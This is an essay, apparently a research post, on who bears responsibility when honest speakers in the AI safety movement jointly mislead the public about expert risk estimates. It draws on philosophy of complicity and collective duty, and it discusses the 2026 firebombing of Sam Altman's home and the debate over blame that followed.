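A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in 2026 that the movement had been too careful. He had received nine AI safety emails in a week, averaging 2,699 words each. He thought that "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" could have changed the public debate, but that the movement killed its momentum by adding caveats and describing scenarios that turn out well. He wanted everybody to join "the chorus" and say that we would probably all die. He thought people could "start hedging a bit" once the public was frightened enough to pay attention.

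Most members could not honestly repeat this message. The median estimate at the February 2026 summit was only 25 per cent, so at least half of those who answered would have been claiming something they didn't believe. The plan would mislead the public through individual lies rather than through the combined effect of honest statements. It also depends on the audience not knowing about the second stage, since a warning would move few people if the speaker added that the caveats would follow next year.

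The commenter offers no evidence that caveats reduced the book's influence. There may be other reasons it didn't get more front-page coverage, since extinction warnings performed worst in the message tests. His complaint about length is much stronger. "Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and many experts think it could kill us" is short and alarming, and almost anyone in the movement could say it honestly.

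Another commenter replied that amateurs already spread the blunt version without instructions, citing reporting by the journalist Celia Ford on a training programme for video creators. The organisers imposed little message discipline and told participants that they needn't post about AI at all. The message that AI will kill us still emerged, including on protest posters reading "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE". The organisers reportedly measured success in views per dollar. That measure could favour whichever message gets the most attention, even if nobody intended everyone to say the same thing.

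### What the written rules cover

PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* is the most detailed set of rules. It tells members to use simple language, show their emotions, avoid spreading rumours and emphasise uncertainty. It also tells them not to say that AI will take over, or that AGI will arrive in a given number of years. The rule against "tactical self-censorship" is unusual because it is based on what happens when many people do the same thing. The document says that some organisations hide how worried they are to protect their credibility, and that PauseAI can't copy them "because if we all do, no-one is left to speak the truth".

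That rule summarizes Leahy and Alfour's argument, but it guards only against too much reassurance. PauseAI has no matching rule for when every group quotes the same frightened scientists and nobody mentions the calmer ones. It advises members to defer to experts by showing people polls and by pointing out that the three most cited AI scientists all warn of extinction. The claim about the three scientists may be accurate, but unlike a poll, it can't show how far experts disagree.

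PauseAI's *Core Messaging and Talking Points*, a playbook for its spokespeople, says it deliberately highlights a subset of the organisation's positions. It advises starting with what the public already sees, such as AI writing emails, rather than "science fiction". This is a reasonable way to explain a difficult subject, and because the playbook is public, anyone can compare it with the full list of positions. But one of its messages says that most experts believe superintelligence "could" arrive within ten years, while the supporting note says that most researchers believe transformative AI "will" be here within a decade. A spokesperson who follows the playbook may express more certainty than the *Communication Strategy* allows.

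PauseAI says in its statement of values that it doesn't sugarcoat its message and that members must be "extra careful to not look crazy". These two aims can conflict when a member's honest estimate of the risk is 90 per cent. PauseAI's code of conduct applies to behaviour at its own events and in its online spaces.

ControlAI describes its manner with lawmakers as "clear, honest, and direct", in García Martínez's words. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* says that the briefings aim to create common knowledge about extinction risk and to get lawmakers to take a public stance. Unlike a rule about a speaker's own words, this goal concerns what a whole audience believes, but it covers the existence of the risk and not the range of expert opinion about it. A parliament in which everyone had heard of the danger and thought that experts were nearly certain of it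 would meet ControlAI's goal.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, says bluntly that it wants to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and contrasts this aim with the compromises that policymakers usually make (MIRI 2024). It also calls candid and honest communication "a good default". These commitments concern MIRI's own views. When a critic asked for something closer to the opinion of scientists in general, a defender of MIRI replied that it was not a natural fit to be the neutral mouthpiece of scientific consensus. That seems fair, since an organisation that believes the consensus is wrong can't be expected to speak for it, but someone else then has to.

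In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a member of MIRI's communications team writes that respectability may be overrated but credibility is not. The writer says the whole team struggles to meet its own very high standards, and that this best explains why MIRI had published disappointingly little in the previous six months. A group that checks every sentence will usually publish less than one that doesn't. Its care improves what it says but leaves more of the public's attention to less careful speakers.

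## Who is responsible for the overall impression

The movement's written rules mostly cover how members speak for their own organisations. They don't settle who is responsible when everyone follows the rules and the public is still misled. Suppose a newspaper interviews only the three most worried members of the invented movement of ten, who truthfully estimate the risk at 30, 50 and 95 per cent. Its readers average these figures and wrongly conclude that the movement typically puts the risk at about 58 per cent.

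"Who is responsible for the overall impression?" can mean who is to blame for it or who should do something about it. The philosophers Fleisher and Šešelja separate these questions in *Responsibility for Collective Epistemic Harms*, and the answers can differ. A member who was on holiday during the interviews isn't to blame for them, but she may still be the best person to write to the editor.

### Each speaker answers only for his or her own words

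The simplest answer is that each speaker is responsible for their own statements, and nobody is responsible for the overall impression. Boult's *Epistemic Complicity* quotes the philosopher H.D. Lewis, who in 1948 thought it especially certain that nobody can be responsible "in the properly ethical sense, for the conduct of another".

The best argument for this view is that the member at 95 per cent can check that she believes what she says, but can't choose whom else the newspaper interviews. If she were responsible for the overall impression, whether she could speak honestly about her own beliefs would depend on how many interviews other people had given. She might have to turn one down because two people with similar views had already been interviewed.

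A campaigner can also defend one-sidedness by comparing herself to a defence lawyer, who leaves out whatever hurts her client. Few people call this dishonest, because the prosecutor will bring up what she omits and the jury hears both sides. The campaigner might say that AI companies have plenty of people to reassure the public, so her job is to present the other side. Milgrom and Roberts's work on competing speakers gives this argument some support, provided the speakers' interests are opposed enough.

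David Luban, a philosopher of legal ethics, called this defence the "adversary system excuse" and argued in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) that it is weaker than many lawyers think. He found it most convincing in criminal defence, where one person faces the power of the state, but thought it did little in most civil cases to excuse conduct that would be wrong for anyone else.

A campaigner has even less excuse than a civil lawyer for presenting only one side. Courts have rules of evidence and make the jury hear both sides, whereas a newspaper reader can stop after one article. Jurors also know which side each lawyer is on, but a professor who signs an open letter looks like a neutral expert.

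The main objection to the view is that nobody may be responsible for a false belief that several people could easily have prevented. Its defenders can reduce the number of such cases by holding speakers responsible for what their words foreseeably convey. Someone who answers a question about AI researchers in general by saying "I know several who put it above fifty per cent" is then responsible for the false suggestion that this is typical. But this does not make the newspaper's three interviewees responsible, because the newspaper asked them only for their own estimates and each gave a complete answer.

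### Those who lend a claim credibility

Clinkenbeard (2023) assigns responsibility much more widely in *Collective Deception*. The paper is about the tobacco industry's disinformation campaigns, which Lackey would analyse as group lies. Clinkenbeard objects that these campaigns misrepresented scientific knowledge and not just what the companies believed. The companies also needed scientists, doctors and reputable publishers to make doubts about the science look respectable.

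On this account, a diffuse network is responsible for the deception. People belong to it by making an implausible view more credible, even if they never assert it themselves. A scientist who sits on an industry committee, for example, may never say that cigarettes are safe, but his presence suggests that serious people think the question is open.

The idea that people lend their credibility to a shared text seems to fit the AI safety movement better than any theory that needs a spokesperson. Moshe Vardi, for example, signed the 2023 pause letter although he rejected most of it. A reader who took his signature as evidence that he feared losing control of civilisation was relying on the credibility he had lent to the letter.

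But the tobacco case has two features that the movement mostly lacks. The companies knew the evidence didn't support the doubt they were trying to create, so everyone who helped them was helping to deceive the public. Scientists had also settled whether smoking causes cancer. AI researchers still disagree about the chance of catastrophe, so someone who lends credibility to an estimate of 50 per cent isn't making a refuted view look respectable.

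The account applies more easily to claims about what experts think, because surveys can show that these are wrong. If an eminent researcher shares a post claiming that most AI researchers expect extinction, she makes a false claim more believable, and her sincerity only partly excuses her if she could have looked up the figures. The same is true of an equally eminent researcher who tells a legislator that nobody serious believes in extinction risk.

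Responsibility can also extend to too many people. Buck Shlegeris lent *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* some credibility by recommending it, but it would be unfair to blame him if somebody else quoted his praise without his objections. If scientists thought they would have to answer for every use of their names, many would stop signing anything. The public might then conclude that scientists weren't worried, which could be just as wrong.

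### Complicity

Boult thinks people can be responsible for an error that is mainly someone else's. His account is narrower than Clinkenbeard's because it depends on what the helper knew. A person is complicit in another's epistemic harm or wrongdoing (one that damages people's knowledge or the way they form beliefs) only if the person:

1. contributes to it causally, and does so voluntarily or at least not by accident;
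2. knows about the contribution, or is to blame for not knowing; and
3. knows that the result is epistemically wrong or harmful, or is to blame for not knowing.

He adapts these conditions from an account of moral complicity by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. In their example, a man wants sleeping pills so that he can drug his husband and go out with a lover. A doctor who knows this and prescribes the pills for the money is complicit, even though he doesn't care whether the affair succeeds. The doctor would not be complicit if he reasonably thought the pills were for the man himself.

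Boult's example is Carl, a newscaster who writes divisive monologues because they bring in viewers. Carl doesn't share his audience's aim of finding out the truth about politics, but he is still complicit in their bad reasoning because he knows how his programme affects them.

Carl isn't a sincere speaker, since he disbelieves much of what he says, but the three conditions don't require a lie. Suppose the newspaper's headline reads "AI safety movement puts chance of doom at 58 per cent". The member whose estimate is 50 per cent knows that most of her colleagues would give a far lower figure, and shares the article without comment because it will help her petition. Her interview was blameless, since she didn't know whom else the newspaper would quote, but sharing the article meets all three conditions. Though it is hard to see what would excuse her, these are only minimum conditions, so meeting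 them doesn't prove that she is complicit.

The account is harder to apply when each contribution is tiny. If 50,000 people share the article, her sharing it probably doesn't change what the public believes. The philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses a much graver case of this kind, the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, which involved at least 1,000 planes and 8,000 crewmen. Many crews dropped their bombs after the firestorm had started. Kutz holds each crewman complicit anyway, because each intended to do his part in a shared project.

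Boult prefers a causal account and thinks it can handle such cases. Kutz's approach would be less useful here, because sincere members of the movement share a project of warning people, and few intend to help mislead anyone. His approach would therefore make it hard to hold the woman who shared the headline responsible, because she was helping her own petition and had agreed on nothing with the newspaper.

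### A duty to organise first

Fleisher and Šešelja's account of responsibility applies to the seven members whom the newspaper didn't interview, because it starts from what people could prevent together. Complicity and lent credibility don't apply to them, since they contributed nothing by staying silent.

In one example of the problem, twelve children are swimming at a beach when the wind starts to carry them out to sea. Three parents are present, and each has time to save only one child by swimming. Two adults could save all twelve with a nearby boat. Most people feel that the parents have a duty to save all the children, but no single parent can do so, and the three of them aren't an organisation that could have duties of its own.

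Frank Hindriks, a philosopher whose work they build on, solves this by dividing the duty into two stages. Each parent must first tell the others about the boat, try to get them to help, and listen if another parent suggests helping. Once enough of them agree, they have a duty as a group to save the children. If they never agree, the group never acquires that duty, but each parent who didn't try is individually to blame.

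Fleisher and Šešelja apply the same two stages to harms to knowledge. In the 1980s some archaeologists noticed that sexist assumptions were distorting their discipline's picture of the past. An archaeologist could have protected her own beliefs by discounting the biased work, but biased studies would have kept appearing. On this account, she also had a duty to raise the problem with her colleagues. A safety researcher who privately allows for alarmist headlines or bland company statements is in a similar position, because doing so may keep her own beliefs accurate but doesn't help the public.

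The account also explains why staying silent wouldn't solve the problem. If the member who says 30 per cent declines her interview to improve the balance, the newspaper rings the member who says 20 per cent instead, and the average readers come away with falls only from 58 to 55 per cent. But if she gives the interview and adds that six of her nine colleagues say 10 per cent or less, and the newspaper prints this, she could correct the impression on her own. Members would then need to act together only if editors tend to cut that sentence, which they probably would unless several interviewees insisted on it.

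The beach example is also too simple, because every parent agrees that drowning is bad, while members of the movement disagree about what the public should believe. The member at 95 per cent thinks the readers' belief of 58 per cent is too low. If the aim is to give people the right view of AI, she has no reason to help lower it. She could still agree that readers are wrong about her colleagues, which gives the movement a reason to correct that error first.

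Fleisher and Šešelja also accept the common principle that people have a duty to prevent a harm only if they are in a position to know about it and see a reasonably promising way to prevent it. Unlike the parents, who can see the children, nobody in the movement can see what the public thinks AI experts believe, so members' first duty to one another may be to find out.

Philosophers more often object that an unorganised group isn't the kind of thing that can have duties. Fleisher and Šešelja reply that the limit on what can have duties is meant to excuse small children and animals, and needn't excuse groups of competent adults.

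### People whom an audience treats as representatives

Wendy Salkin, a philosopher at Stanford, argues in *Speaking for Others* (2024) that a person can come to represent a group without being elected or formally chosen. An audience only has to treat them as speaking for the group. This gives them power over how outsiders see the group, and that power brings some duties, even if they never wanted the role.

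Jacob Coxon fits this description well. Nobody at Anthropic chose him, but when he wrote about what "the people building AI" believe, a huge audience formed its impression of them from his words. Eliezer Yudkowsky is another example. Many people take his views for the movement's, although its other members often disagree with him. As Salkin's account explains, such people should take more care than an unknown commenter who writes the same sentence, because they have more power to mislead and usually know it.

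Her book is mainly about marginalised groups, and the duties it describes are owed largely to the people represented. Coxon's colleagues could therefore complain if he misdescribed their views. A misled reader would need a further argument to complain, though probably a short one, because an error about what the colleagues believe affects readers too.

One objection is that audiences can choose the movement's representatives badly. An opponent could put its strangest member on television as its spokesman, giving him duties he never accepted. This would be unfair if the duties were heavy, but an unwilling representative can do much to correct the impression with one sentence, such as "Most people who work on this give lower numbers than I do." An unusually optimistic researcher should be equally ready to say that most give higher ones.

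### Journalists, platforms, opponents and audiences

People outside the movement do much of the selecting. The newspaper in the example could have prevented the error more easily than any of its interviewees, because it knew whom it had called and was the only party with all three interviews. An editor who turned Coxon's claim about his colleagues into Coxon's own prediction likewise had the original sentence available.

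Garry's List, a site hostile to the movement, accuses mainstream outlets of putting researchers with apocalyptic views on their front pages because such stories get clicks. If that is right, the outlets resemble Carl. They know which stories they are choosing and why, even if they don't want readers to believe anything false.

Platforms also choose which posts people see, through software. Only they can tell how many users saw a dramatic post but not the calmer reply, so they have a duty to check, even if no employee ever picked a post. The movement's opponents are responsible for presenting its most extreme member as typical, and for offering reassurance that goes beyond the evidence.

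Audiences bear some responsibility too. Boult describes Carl's viewers as blameworthy for their own reasoning, despite Carl's tricks. But Enke's participants neglected missing information even when they knew the rule that hid it and had money at stake, so it would be harsh to blame a busy newspaper reader much for doing the same.

One party's fault for a misleading impression doesn't reduce another's. A campaigner who knowingly shares a newspaper's misleading headline is no less at fault because the newspaper is also to blame. People in the AI debate often argue as though blaming others reduced their own fault. Campaigners point to journalists, journalists to their sources, and companies to campaigners.

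### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set fire to a gate and hurt nobody. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck its glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police say they found him with kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning", which called for the killing of AI executives and listed names and addresses.

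According to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, he also faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and pleaded not guilty to them on 5 May. The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in custody. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might be a co-conspirator.

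On 8 July a judge set the preliminary hearing in the state case for 19 August. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defendant's lawyer said his client had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack. The defendant had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which can replace prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not asking for it. At that point no court had convicted him of anything.

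Moreno-Gama had been a member of PauseAI's public server on the chat platform Discord. After the attack, PauseAI (2026) said that he had joined about two years earlier, had posted 34 messages and had no role in the organisation. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. His username was "Butlerian Jihadist", after a crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

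eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* quotes posts and Discord messages, some of them from PauseAI's server. In one he reportedly wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The sentence looks sinister now, but someone organising a march could have written it.

Several people quickly blamed the wider movement. NonZero Newsletter reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, linked the attack to the "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" of "the Doomers", and said spreading such ideas has consequences. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, concluded from the Discord posts that rhetoric about existential risk had shaped a long process of radicalisation. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical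 Ideology* says in its subheading that the movement "has spawned a new wave of political violence".

Dossier also counts a second incident that weekend, in which police arrested two people after someone reportedly fired a gun at Altman's home. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, police released them pending investigation, and they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama. A reader who attributes both incidents to the movement's followers may therefore get a false impression of the movement, this time from its critics.

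### A belief and a firebomb

Responsibility for what someone believes about AI is different from responsibility for what he does about it. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that Moreno-Gama told a podcast before the attack that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". That prediction is more pessimistic than the typical answer at the February 2026 summit of AI safety leaders, but some respected researchers would agree with it. So even if he got the belief from the movement, it doesn't follow that anyone misled him.

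The belief also does not lead to violence by itself. A person must also think that a particular executive is to blame, that attacking him would make AI less dangerous, and that violence is permissible. Someone could accept or reject these claims whether they put the risk at 5 per cent or 95 per cent. Correcting the public's impression of expert opinion would therefore do little to rule out an attack.

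The movement's speakers differ in how many of these further steps they encourage. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a prediction. Stop AI, as Garry's List quotes it, described its lawbreaking protests as an attempt to slow OpenAI down "in their attempted murder of everyone". That phrase casts a company's employees as attackers, and many people think violence against an attacker can be justified. Stop AI is more responsible for that suggestion than PauseAI or a professor who gives an estimate of 50 per cent, even though the group practises non-violence and there is no public proof that Moreno-Gama had read the phrase.

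Critics might reply that the attack was foreseeable. Transformer, which is far friendlier to the movement, argues that it may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about extinction before building a broad coalition to turn their anger into political action. But almost any alarming message can foreseeably lead to violence if enough people hear it. If 100 million people hear a warning and it moves one in 10 million of them to violence, there will be ten attackers, whether the warning is true or false. The risk of violence alone doesn't justify hiding a real danger, but it is a reason to take easy precautions, such as telling frightened people what they can lawfully do.

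Abrams places much of the responsibility on company leaders. She argues that their apocalyptic language may be making violence worse, and quotes warnings by Elon Musk and Altman. But if talking about extinction makes a speaker responsible for the firebomb, then Altman is partly responsible for an attack on his own home, which nobody seems to believe. Abrams wants leaders to be open about the risks but to avoid "doomerism". This is reasonable advice about tone, but it is less useful to a speaker who honestly thinks the chance of extinction is 50 per cent, because no accurate statement of that view will sound calm.

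### Disavowal and guilt by association

PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The Future of Life Institute, which had no reported connection to Moreno-Gama, published its chief executive's condemnation the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

PauseAI had the better reason to speak, because some commentators were calling the suspect a PauseAI activist and it knew facts that could settle whether he was. A duty to disavow an act makes sense when people could reasonably connect a group to it and the group can tell them something they don't know. The count of 34 messages was more useful than the condemnation, because a group that secretly approved of the attack would have condemned it too.

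According to The Decoder (2026), PauseAI banned the suspect's account after the attack, and a moderator began deleting his messages as part of the usual procedure for bans. The deletion may have been innocent, but outsiders needed those messages to check what PauseAI said about him. An organisation with a duty to correct an impression should also keep the evidence.

Guilt by association means treating a connection as proof of support without asking what the group did. Anyone could join PauseAI's server, and the man posted 34 messages there in two years. If that made PauseAI responsible for him, any organisation with a public forum would be responsible for everyone who used it. PauseAI would have deserved blame if he had announced his plan there and the moderators had ignored it.

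A duty to disavow others can also turn into guilt by association if it has no limit. Critics could demand a new condemnation after every incident, and each one would remind people of the supposed link. One clear statement with checkable facts ought to be enough unless new facts come out.

Disavowing a colleague's estimate is different from disavowing his violence. A researcher who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent can disagree with a colleague who puts it at 95 without implying that he did something shameful. If moderate members condemned every high estimate the way they condemn violence, people who held such views would stop sharing them, and the public would think the movement was less worried than it is.

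### What speakers could do

Speakers can most easily meet the duty by giving their own estimate when they warn about AI or play down the danger, and by saying what it covers. "I think there's about a 10 per cent chance that AI kills most people this century" leaves much less to guess than "AI could kill us all". Giving a numerical range seems to reduce trust only slightly, at least on factual subjects, and speakers who have no number can say so.

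An audience can't tell from one person's estimate whether it is typical, so organisations could also publish the range of views. A leaflet has room for "About half of AI researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and about a quarter put it at 1 per cent or less." These figures, from the latest AI Impacts survey, would correct both the impression that all experts are terrified and the impression that hardly any are worried.

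The most demanding step is to correct a misreading that helps one's own side. ControlAI could add to its home page that the statement lawmakers signed does not ask for a prohibition of superintelligence. A safety adviser could tell legislators who take him for an optimist that he isn't one. Speakers give up an advantage when they make such corrections, which is partly why audiences have reason to believe them. The duty must have limits, because a well-known speaker could spend every day correcting strangers on the internet. But it seems fair to expect one plain correction when the misreading is common and the speaker knows about it.

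The philosopher Sissela Bok offers a test for cases in between. In *Lying* (1978), she asks whether a person who deceives could defend the choice publicly to reasonable people, including the people deceived. This goes further than asking whether a plan would still work once announced. A confidence trick may keep working on people who miss the announcement. A surprise party fails if the guest hears about it, but most guests would accept the reasons for the secret.

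A campaigner could pass Bok's test for using a short slogan by saying that nobody reads long leaflets and that the full argument is on her website. Most readers would accept this. But she couldn't pass by saying, "I knew you thought all experts agreed with me, and I didn't correct you because you were more likely to sign." False reassurance would also fail the test. Suppose that after the attack on Altman's home, safety researchers had agreed to give lower estimates of the danger than they believed, for fear of inspiring another attacker. They would have had to tell the public, "We hid the danger from all of you because a few of you might be violent." Few reasonable people would accept that from experts they relied on.

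The test must be adjusted to cover collective misleading. Each of five groups could publicly defend quoting the same three frightened scientists, since those scientists are eminent and their arguments persuaded the group. The problem arises only when all five do it. Members would have to ask whether they could defend the whole pattern, in which every group quotes these three and none mentions the rest, and to do that they need to know what the other groups are doing.

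### Why coordination makes the movement more answerable

The two-stage duty is relevant again here, but it raises a difficulty because members can best correct a false impression by coordinating, and a movement that coordinates its messages becomes more like a single speaker. Fleisher and Šešelja illustrate this change with twentieth-century medical researchers, who gave up too early on the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. If nobody tried to organise a rescue of the idea, only individuals are to blame. In an invented variation, the researchers agree to rescue it but spend so long discussing how to award the grants that the idea is abandoned anyway. People can then blame the researchers as a group for failing to carry out what they agreed to do.

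An AI safety movement would be in the same position if it agreed to correct the public's picture of expert opinion and then didn't. Its members couldn't avoid blame by staying disorganised, because on this account each member who refuses to help organise is to blame for refusing.

How much the members take on depends on what they coordinate. In the invented movement of ten, four arrangements would have quite different results:

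| What members agree to do | What the audience hears | What they answer for together |
|---|---|---|
| Each states his or her own estimate | Whichever estimates journalists pick | Very little beyond keeping the agreement |
| All cite one survey of the members | A median of 10 per cent, with half between 5 and 30 | Whether the survey is fair, and whether they cite it when it doesn't suit them |
| All give the same figure, 10 per cent | Complete agreement, which doesn't exist | A joint claim that misstates the views of eight of the ten |
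| Appoint a spokesperson | Whatever the spokesperson says | Everything the spokesperson says with their authority |

Agreeing on a single figure would be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. The audience would hear the right median, but eight of the ten members would have to misstate their views, and listeners would lose the useful information that the members disagree. Agreement among speakers is evidence only if they could have disagreed, so a journalist who learned that the members had settled on 10 per cent in a meeting would be right to give their ten interviews no more weight than one.

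Appointing a spokesperson would bring the movement closer to being able to tell a group lie in Lackey's sense. It would also give a misled reader someone to ask for a correction.

Citing a shared survey takes much less organisation. A member whose estimate is 95 per cent and one whose estimate is 1 per cent can both cite it without changing what they say about AI. Members would still have to agree on who runs the survey, whom it counts as a member and how it words the question, and the result would embarrass some of them. If half the groups then cited it only when it helped their case, the public could fairly hold the movement to its promise.
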